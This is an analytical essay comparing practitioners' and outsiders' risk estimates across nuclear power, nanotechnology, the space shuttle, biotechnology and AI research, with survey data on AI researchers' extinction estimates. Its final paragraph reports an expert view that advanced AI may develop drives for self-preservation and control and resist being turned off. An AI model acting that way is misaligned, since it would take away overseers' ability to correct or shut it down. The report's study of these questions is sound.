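All of these surveys questioned people only once. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show when the gap appears. Researchers could ask engineering students, before they apply for jobs, to estimate the percentage chance of a specified accident at a nuclear plant in the next 20 years. They would ask again just before each person's first day at work, after initial training, and one and five years later. They would have to keep surveying the students who went to work elsewhere and the people who left the industry.

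Suppose that engineering students typically estimated a risk at 1 in 1,000 before applying for jobs, while those who later joined the nuclear industry estimated it at 1 in 10,000. The recruits who were still there after five years had started at 1 in 20,000 and now say 1 in 60,000. Their current estimate is 60 times lower than that of the original students. Differences in who joined account for a factor of 10, differences in who left for a factor of 2, and changes among those who stayed for a factor of 3. If students who went to bridge-building firms had also lowered their estimates by a factor of 1.5 over the same five years, only a factor of 2 of the change among those who stayed could be attributed to nuclear work.

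Even such a study could miss a real change. Opinions fluctuate, and people are more likely to apply to a nuclear plant in a year when they happen to think the risk is lower than they usually do. Their risk estimates would tend to drift back up afterwards. If the job lowered those estimates by the same amount, the study would show no change. Asking people several times before they apply would help show their usual opinion.

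A lottery would deal with this problem better. If a nuclear training programme had more suitable applicants than places and chose among them at random, the winners and losers would start with the same views on average. Any later difference between the groups would come from the programme and the work that followed, provided the researchers kept in touch with nearly everyone, including people who dropped out.

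Researchers would need other comparisons to find out why people changed. A drop right after a safety course, mainly among those who had learned the most from it, would suggest that the training caused it. To test for conformity, a plant could assign new staff to teams at random. If the teams did the same work and had the same records, but recruits who joined confident teams became more confident than those who joined worried teams, their colleagues were probably influencing them.

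Motivated belief is the hardest to detect because a comfortable belief can also be well founded. Researchers could test for it using events that happen often enough to check, such as unplanned shutdowns. They could give staff at two similar plants the same records for both, then pay them for accurate predictions of next year's shutdowns at each. If each plant's staff predicted fewer shutdowns at their own plant than the other plant's staff predicted for it, and fewer than actually happened, better information would be an unlikely explanation. This result would show that attachment to a plant can distort its employees' estimates, though it would not prove that they were too optimistic about a meltdown.

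## Fields whose practitioners see more danger than outsiders do

In 2007, American nanoscientists were more worried than the public about two of seven possible harms from nanotechnology. These scientists depend on the field for a living, and many probably chose it because they liked it, so attachment to a field does not always make people discount its dangers.

Nanotechnology produces materials and devices whose key parts are thousands of times smaller than the width of a hair. At that size, a substance can behave differently. Silver is harmless in a spoon, for example, but silver nanoparticles kill bacteria.

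### The American surveys of 2007

In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) put identically worded questions to 363 nanoscientists by post and 1,015 adults by telephone. They chose scientists who had written frequently cited nanotechnology papers, so the sample consisted of successful researchers in the field rather than people employed to regulate it.

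Nanotechnology scientists were more worried than the public about pollution and new health problems. Pollution concerned 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public, and health problems concerned more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison press release *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*. The public worried more about the other five risks: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots. About one in ten members of the public saw a risk from such robots, compared with one in twenty scientists, according to *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), a summary from the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative.

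The difference on pollution is barely larger than chance could easily produce in samples of this size, but the evidence for a difference on health is stronger. Even so, most of the scientists did not share either worry, and they expected more benefits from nanotechnology than the public did in every category. Scheufele told the university that the scientists were saying nobody had done the research to find out whether there were problems, not that there were any.

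The scientists had also heard more about the possible harms. In late 2006 an environmental group lobbied the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles under pesticide law. Amazon and Sharper Image then removed the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products. Scheufele and colleagues say that the public hardly noticed and news coverage of nanotechnology was mostly positive.

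### Later surveys and other countries

Even in 2007, experts did not consistently see more risk in nanotechnology than the public did. Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, asked 375 lay people and 46 experts in Switzerland about 20 uses of nanotechnology and found that the experts saw less risk. Ho, Scheufele and Corley (2011), in *Value Predispositions, Mass Media, and Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology*, also found that the public saw more risk than experts did. That is compatible with the American result, because the scientists in that study were more worried about only two of the seven risks.

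An Australian survey from 2013 contradicts the American result on health. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* (Capon, Gillespie and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 1,355 members of the public and 341 people involved in nanotechnology (301 academics, 19 government officials and 21 people in business). The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed that manufactured nanomaterials were a risk.

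| Risk | Public | Academics | Government | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To my health | 66 | 27 | 21 | 5 |
| In food | 85 | 55 | 33 | 20 |
| In cosmetics and sunscreens | 72 | 40 | 44 | 11 |
| In medicines | 71 | 33 | 16 | 5 |
| In pesticides | 64 | 39 | 35 | 24 |
| In tennis racquets and computers | 40 | 7 | 11 | 0 |

The Australian academics were about as likely to see a health risk as the American scientists had been six years earlier. Among the public, 66% saw a risk in Australia, compared with 20% in the United States. Some of this gap must come from the questions. The Australians heard a short description of nanomaterials and the products that contain them, then agreed or disagreed that these were a risk to their own health. The Americans were asked whether nanotechnology might lead to new health problems. But the comparison suggests that the American reversal was due more to an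 unusually calm public than to unusually worried scientists.

The American public may have become more worried about nanotechnology. *Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?* followed a panel of 76 citizens whose views of the technology at first resembled those of 177 experts. By the first follow-up survey, the panel's views had begun to diverge from the experts', particularly on social risks.

### Radon

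Radon seeps from the ground into buildings and can cause lung cancer. In a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, Swedish experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated the risk from radon as high as the public did, although they rated all the hazards of nuclear technology as low. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), part of a European research project on disasters, describes the study.

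In Sweden, the gap between experts' and the public's risk ratings disappeared for radon. Belgian radiation professionals rated natural radiation as riskier than the public did. Neither group of experts can have been playing down the risk of radiation in general, whether from habit or from confidence in their skill.

### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

People who work on the same technology can disagree about its risk by a factor of a thousand. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he writes that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose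 only one.

The record of earlier rockets did not support the managers' figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought careful inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

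Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would make a mission fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

He based his own estimate on about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of engine running time. Only three of these happened in the second half of that time, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant one failure per engine in 500 missions, not counting the known faults that nobody had fixed.

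Rocketdyne's engineers gave an estimate about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did, so engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. Rocketdyne's staff presumably knew the engine very well, but their employer also sold it. The independent consultant gave the highest estimate, so the shuttle isn't a case of practitioners seeing more danger than outside experts do. It does show that some practitioners can come close to an outsider's estimate while their colleagues are far below it.

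The engineers had seen the eroded seals and cracked turbine blades, while managers might have known mainly that the flights had succeeded. Seniority alone doesn't explain the managers' low risk estimate, because managers at Korean nuclear plants rated hazards higher than their staff did. NASA's managers may not have believed their own estimate. Feynman could not tell whether they exaggerated for the public's benefit or for their own. He spoke to only some of the people involved, several of them informally, so his figures don't come from a survey of NASA.

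### Biologists who warned about their own research

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. Over the next two years, researchers found easier ways to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists at a 1973 conference voted by a large majority to send a letter of concern to the US National Academy of Sciences, but only a narrow majority voted to publish it.

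In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published their own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would add DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experiments continued without any known harm. James Watson later regretted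 signing the 1974 letter that had called for the pause.

The second warning concerned mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of most of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering many of their immune defences, which recognise molecules by shape. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make one, and they asked researchers not to try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

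Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict. A ban on making mirror organisms had much more support than limits on earlier steps toward them. One disputed step is making a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that could help produce long-lasting drugs but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell.

Like the virology petitions, neither warning shows what biologists in general believed. If a field had 5,000 researchers and only 1% were alarmed, those 50 people could write either document. Public warnings by AI researchers have the same limitation. The 1973 vote is slightly better evidence because it included people who hadn't volunteered to raise an alarm, though only those at one conference.

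### Whether the protector role explains the exceptions

Sjöberg's distinction between promoters and protectors fits radon well, since radiation experts warn people about radon but don't produce it. In *Scientists versus Regulators*, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) tested a similar distinction with a 2010 survey of 404 nanotechnology experts in the United States and Canada. Of these, 180 were scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials, 121 studied the materials' effects on health and the environment, and 103 worked for government bodies, mostly in regulation.

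The developers rated the risks of 14 uses and situations lowest, and the regulators rated them highest. On an index of all 14, the two groups' averages were about half a standard deviation apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 70% of the regulators saw more risk than the average developer did. Of the developers, 61% thought the benefits of nanotechnology greatly outweighed its risks, compared with 28% of the regulators.

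An expert's role, such as developer or regulator, accounted for only 4% of the variation in perceived risk. Its effect was no longer significant once Beaudrie and colleagues adjusted for sex, education, discipline and type of employer. Role may still matter, because nearly all the regulators worked for government and most developers were physical scientists, so adjusting for employer and discipline also removes much of the difference in role.

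The protector role explains the biologists' warnings less well, because Berg, Boyer and Adamala were developing the technologies they warned about. Calling them protectors because they issued a warning would only restate what they did. The American nanoscientists of 2007 were mostly not protectors either, yet they worried more than the public did about health risks.

### Whether novelty explains them

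Nanomaterials, recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria were all too new to have a safety record, which may explain why practitioners were more worried than outsiders. Biologists in 1974 had nothing like the decades of operation that reactor engineers can point to. The relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules fits this explanation, since concern fell as harmless experiments accumulated.

Beaudrie and colleagues found that experts who thought the risks of nanomaterials were new and uncertain also tended to rate them higher (a correlation of 0.39), and the relationship held after adjustment for the other factors. Experts who thought the benefits were new did not rate the risks differently. But experts' ratings of ten other technologies and products, such as vaccines and nuclear power, were a stronger predictor of their views on nanomaterials (0.48). Generally cautious people may be quicker to call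 a risk uncertain, so part of the apparent effect of novelty may be due to general caution.

Novelty can't fully explain why practitioners in some fields see more danger than outsiders do. Genetically modified food was new in the 1990s, and scientists mostly saw less risk in it than the public did. Experts also see more risk in radon than the public does, even though radon has been around as long as the Earth.

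A broader version of the idea, that practitioners worry when what they know about a hazard does not reassure them, fits more of the cases. Radon has a long record of causing lung cancer. The shuttle engineers had watched parts fail, and the nanoscientists knew that the toxicity studies were missing. By contrast, scientists who worked on modified crops may have felt that they understood the changes they were making. However, this explanation was fitted to the cases after the fact and would need to be tested on technologies chosen in advance.

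### Whether public unawareness explains them

Practitioners can be more worried than the public because the public has not heard of the hazard. In 1973, few people outside biology knew about recombinant DNA. After scientists warned of its risks, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated public hearings in 1976 and temporarily halted some experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. In a survey by MacIntyre and colleagues, people likewise became more concerned about a laboratory accident after reading about flu experiments.

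In the Australian survey, however, people who had never heard of nanotechnology were the most likely to call it a risk. Those who had talked about it and looked it up were the least likely, although they still worried more than the academics did. The 30% who had never heard of it were judging an unfamiliar word and a short description. Curious people who like new technology may also be more likely to look it up. The survey measured familiarity with nanotechnology but not knowledge of its dangers.

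Lack of awareness can explain why the public worries little, but not why practitioners are worried. The 2007 nanotechnology result seems to have depended both on the public having heard mostly good news and on scientists knowing which studies were missing. If so, such reversals will usually be temporary, because a warning that reaches the public can make it more worried than the practitioners.

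## Whether practitioners' lower estimates are more accurate

Practitioners see less danger than the public in some fields and more in others. The only way to tell who is wrong is to compare the estimates with what actually happened.

In 1994 Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed research on expert judgement and found good performance in only six studies and poor performance in nine. They argued that experts do well when the task resembles their daily work and provides the data and feedback they need to improve. If either condition is missing, an expert may do no better than a novice.

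### Forecasters, card dealers and underwriters

Weather forecasting meets both conditions. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she said 70%. Wright and colleagues describe an evaluation in which US National Weather Service forecasters were more accurate than the available statistical methods for some kinds of weather.

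Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands every week, but when researchers asked them how often certain hands come up, they did no better than lay people. The researchers suggested the dealers had little reason to pay attention to the results. A dealer can do the job well without knowing the odds, so years of exposure to a risk don't necessarily make someone a good judge of it.

Feedback can also mislead people whose own actions affect the outcome. Wright and colleagues give the example of a waiter who serves some customers badly because he expects them to tip badly. When they do, he thinks he was right about them. An engineer who replaces a valve because she thinks it is about to fail never finds out whether it would have failed. A weather forecaster doesn't have this problem, because her forecast can't change the weather.

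In one of the tasks set by Wright and colleagues, life insurance underwriters were no better than students at directly estimating how likely a condition is to kill someone who has it, although the chief underwriter said this task captured the essence of his staff's daily work. Both groups ranked the conditions quite well but overestimated the chances of death.

The underwriters were more accurate than the other group at comparing two conditions, both on how many times more likely one was to cause death and on how many times more lethal it was to people who had it. But both groups underestimated these ratios. They might, for example, judge a condition 20 times as deadly as another to be only 5 times as deadly.

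Wright and colleagues think underwriters did only slightly better because they get little feedback. Insurers train junior underwriters to match the judgements of senior ones, which produces agreement whether or not the seniors are right. If an underwriter wrongly accepts an applicant, the insurer may not discover the mistake until the applicant dies 20 years into a 25-year policy.

People can also learn about rare events from accidents that happen to others. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, asked 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots and 28 trainees to rate the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. All were men with the same military education, so sex and schooling could not explain any difference. The pilots rated five incidents, including lightning strikes and electrical failures, significantly lower than the trainees did, and four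 of them were among the least frequent. The pilots' ratings also matched the incidents' true relative frequencies more closely.

In this case, practitioners gave lower ratings and also ranked the risks more accurately. The pilots had good feedback, because a committee investigated every accident and sent its report to all units. But the ratings don't show whether the pilots knew how likely any incident was in absolute terms. Pilots with more flying hours also chose riskier options in hypothetical situations, possibly because they were overconfident.

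### Predicting a reactor meltdown

Core melts, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, are rare, but the world's reactors have together run long enough to provide a rough test of the industry's predictions.

The best-known early prediction comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many of them came from the Atomic Energy Commission and national laboratories, so they were closer to practitioners than to the public. American reactors of the type they studied had by then run for a combined total of about 200 years without a core melt. As with the virology laboratories, such a short record was compatible with a wide range of risks, here any rate of core melts up to about 1.5% per reactor per year.

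Rasmussen's team therefore worked from the failure rates of parts. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and traced which safeguards would have to fail before the fuel melted. They combined the probabilities and estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They estimated that their accident probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of five either way. If that also applies to core melts, the range is from once in 100,000 reactor-years to once in 4,000.

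This kind of calculation, like Fouchier's, can greatly underestimate the risk if safeguards fail together, as when one maintenance mistake disables two pumps. An earlier attempt had gone badly wrong partly for that reason. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a contractor in the 1960s put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. Bartel calls the numbers "impossibly optimistic", and the Atomic Energy Commission decided not to rely on them.

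Rasmussen's team did much better, but a review group led by the physicist Hal Lewis concluded in 1978 that the team had considerably underestimated its uncertainty. The group also criticised how the team handled earthquakes, fires and human error. Robert Budnitz, a member of the group, said decades later that the study's accident frequencies were "more or less right".

### What the accident record shows

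*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts 3 to 5 core-damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The total is 3 if the 2011 Fukushima disaster counts as one event, alongside Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and 5 if each of the three reactors damaged at Fukushima counts separately.

There have been no further core melts since then. According to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, 415 reactors are now operating. If about that many have run in each of the 14 years since 2012, they have added roughly 5,800 reactor-years, bringing the total to between 16,000 and 21,000. The table uses the midpoint, about 18,300. The last column shows which rates are compatible with the count at the 95% level if the events are independent.

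| What counts as one event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident | 3 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 2,100 |
| A reactor whose core melted | 5 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 1,600 |

If each accident is counted once, the observed rate is about three times the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that estimate were right, the chance of three or more accidents in 18,300 reactor-years would be about 7%, so the difference could be bad luck. The true rate could be slightly lower than Rasmussen's team estimated, or almost ten times as high.

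Counting accidents tests the 1975 estimate better than counting melted reactors, because the three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent. The same earthquake and tsunami cut off the reactors' normal power supply and flooded their backup generators. Treating all five melted reactors as separate events makes the estimate look much worse, since it implies only about a 0.3% chance of five or more. An estimate of how often a given reactor's core melts should still count all five, but with a wider range than the table gives.

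In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) finds that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even allowing for reasonable changes in safety standards over time and between regions. This conclusion is harsher than that of the comparison above, perhaps because many industry predictions are far lower than 1 in 20,000. For example, WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* the manufacturer Areva's estimate of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR design.

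The record of older reactors can't directly test a claim about a new design. Under the rule of three, it would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident to show that the EPR's accident rate is below 1 in 1.6 million per reactor-year. A fleet of 415 EPRs would need more than 11,000 years to accumulate that many.

### Objections to using the record

An average over all reactors includes designs, such as Chernobyl's, that are quite different from the American water-cooled reactors Rasmussen's team studied. If we leave out Chernobyl, we must also leave out the years that reactors of other designs ran safely. The rate would then be based on only two accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and would be even less certain.

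Reactors have also changed, often because of earlier accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, describe how Three Mile Island led to new emergency instructions and control-room simulators for individual plants. Some nuclear experts conclude that past accidents can't show the present risk, since each one happened to a somewhat different industry. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with companies that learn from their mistakes, and still find stable patterns in those companies' losses.

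Their own data support part of the objection. They collected 174 nuclear accidents and found that the number per reactor that cost at least $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, dropping sharply after Chernobyl and then levelling off. The median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became more prominent. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. The fall in smaller accidents is therefore weak evidence that a meltdown has become less likely.

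Other researchers have found less improvement. *Nuclear security* (2016) reproduces the summary of a statistical study that estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found few or no effects of learning, depending on the database. There have been so few core melts that it is hard to tell whether the industry has become safer or has been lucky.

Rasmussen's team expected later reactors to be safer than the ones they analysed. If they were right about both the early reactors and the improvement, the average rate since 1975 should have been below 1 in 20,000, which makes three accidents slightly more surprising.

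According to Wheatley and colleagues, safety analysts also say that critics misread their predictions, since many calculations cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but an engineer who quotes such a number as the total risk has left out floods and earthquakes. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) notes that calculations also commonly assume that the events that start accidents are independent of the state of the plant's safeguards. A plant whose managers neglect maintenance could easily have both more faults and weaker safeguards.

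### Deaths from a core melt

The public may overestimate how many people a typical core melt kills, even if practitioners underestimate how often cores melt. Rasmussen's team thought the most likely number of early deaths from a core melt was less than one. They put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at about 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, which works out to about one core melt in 150.

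Later cancers could be much more numerous. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team predicted about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That would be about 5,000 over 30 years, far fewer than the 100,000 or more deaths that many respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected in a disastrous year.

These are predictions, and the review group thought the study's evacuation plans were too optimistic. But Three Mile Island fits the prediction that many core melts harm few people, because the public received no significant radiation dose. Chernobyl did far more harm, and researchers still disagree about how many cancers it caused.

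Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes. If they meant a core melt, that was reasonable. At the observed rate of 1 in 6,100 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors has about a 71% chance of at least one core melt in 75 years, and even at 1 in 20,000 the chance is 31%. The opponents also expected hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths, which has much less support. Practitioners can thus underestimate how often accidents happen and still be closer to the truth than their critics about the likely damage.

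### When a practitioner's estimate deserves more weight

An engineer who tests a backup pump every month and records the results can probably judge how often it fails better than any outsider. She can probably also better judge the frequency of leaks, false alarms and unplanned shutdowns, as long as she pays attention to the results. For somewhat rarer events, her estimate deserves extra weight if her industry investigates accidents thoroughly and shares the findings, as the Turkish army did with its pilots.

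Her experience of the plant gives her useful information about its parts but almost no feedback on her estimate of the total risk of a meltdown. The same problem arose in Britain in the early 1990s, when experts had to predict how many people would become ill from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. Their predictions were poor, and Wright and colleagues say that politicians used them selectively to reassure a frightened public.

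It is safer to start from the accident record and adjust it for reasons that outsiders can check. Suppose the engineer puts the risk of a core melt at her plant at one in a million per year, about 160 times lower than the observed rate. She points out that the plant's backup generators are on high ground, where no flood can reach them. If that would have prevented the Fukushima accident but not the other two, it justifies reducing the observed rate by a third, to about 1 in 9,000 per year. She would need much stronger evidence to justify the rest of the difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a similar approach for laboratory infections.

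## What surveys show about AI researchers and AI company staff

Researchers have checked estimates of the risk of reactor meltdowns against a long accident record, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Surveys can still show whether people who work on AI see less danger in it than others do.

The "AI experts" in these surveys work with AI in very different ways. An academic may study how software recognises tumours in scans, and an engineer at a bank may adapt another company's model to detect fraud. Only the staff of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose systems. When judging the risks of those systems, these staff are the practitioners, and the academic is closer to an outside expert. Much of the survey evidence comes from academics, so there is least evidence about frontier company staff, whose position is most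 like a reactor engineer's.

### Experts and the public

In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and ordinary adults in the United States. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of ordinary adults.

That question combines risks with benefits, so an expert could answer positively and still be very worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers hold both views. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 68% thought that good outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad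 outcomes, such as human extinction.

In a 2026 study in *AI & Society* that measured risk and benefit separately, experts rated 71 scenarios involving AI as less risky and more beneficial overall than the public did. This resembles the gap for nuclear power, although experts may have rated some individual scenarios as riskier than the public did, as radiation professionals do with X-rays.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University College London survey that 4,260 researchers from around the world answered in June and July 2024. Most (77%) worked in universities or research organisations. The table compares their answers with those the British public gave in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics.

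| View of AI | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

AI researchers and the public agreed more about harms. When asked how AI could negatively affect people's lives, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, and call this agreement surprising.

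The survey shows that researchers and the public worry about similar things, but not that they see equal danger, because two people can choose the same three harms even if one thinks they are ten times as serious as the other does. It also can't show that researchers see less danger, because their higher opinion of the benefits could explain the whole difference in the first two rows of the table.

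Another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe suggests that AI scientists and the public differ mainly in how they see AI's benefits. Bao and two co-authors sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into five types. The scientists were more likely to be positive about AI (21% against 4%) or ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits (41% against 21%). The public was more likely to be sceptical (25% against 10%). If the sceptics saw high risks and few benefits, as the name suggests, about half of each group saw high risks.

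Sex and education could explain some of the differences in the London survey, since 81% of the researchers were men and 71% had a doctorate. Nationality probably matters less, because researchers based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest.

### Why a main worry is not a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk, which covers human extinction and other catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

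The 3.4% depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Including these would raise the share to at most 12%, because some answers fell into more than one category.

Even an accurate count of main worries would not show how likely researchers think extinction is, because respondents have to choose one worry and can weigh likelihood, severity and urgency however they like. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and the chance of deepfakes disrupting elections within five years at 95%. She may well name deepfakes, because they are much more likely to cause harm and she can already see them. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% may still name it because nothing else would be as bad.

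AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, obtained both kinds of answer from one survey in December 2024. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Yet half of the same researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and the London figure does not show that 97% of AI researchers dismiss existential risk.

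O'Donovan and colleagues also think their results support the idea that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. The survey shows that researchers' worries vary widely, but researchers could disagree this much even if each of them was certain.

### Estimates of the chance of extinction

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in September 2026. The group had written to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 people after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

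The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results.

| Year of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean, which rose by only 2 points, is less prone to such jumps but depends heavily on the quarter of respondents who gave 25% or more.

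Researchers who were worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions against this. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the group paid participants. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so committed campaigners cannot have produced that result. Self-selection can strongly affect results when people know the subject in advance. At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%.

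O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a single probability hides how uncertain they are and treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Some respondents may write "5%" when they mean only that something is unlikely but possible. That could distort the median, but it can't easily explain answers of 25% or more.

AI Impacts in turn criticises the London survey for a response rate of 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. The higher figure includes everyone who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people invited), while the lower includes only the 4,260 people in the analysis (4.3%). By either count, most invited researchers did not respond, which is also true of AI Impacts' surveys.

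These estimates are hard to compare with the public's because polls use different wording. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

Whether the public saw more risk than researchers depends on what "significant" means. If it means a chance of at least 25%, then 37% of the public and 26% of researchers saw a significant risk. If it means at least 10%, the share of researchers rises to 51%, above the public's 37%. A larger share of the public than of researchers seems to be at the high extreme. Even if the 17% of the public who were almost certain meant a 90% chance and everyone else had said zero, the public's mean would be 15%, not far below the researchers' 18%.

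The poll also came 21 months after the AI Impacts survey, in a month when warnings from AI company staff were in the news. Researchers may have changed their minds by then too. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Thirty percent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small and the question too different to establish a trend.

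### Two views of future AI

Researchers who agree about how current AI systems work can still disagree about future ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophic risks is overstated. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

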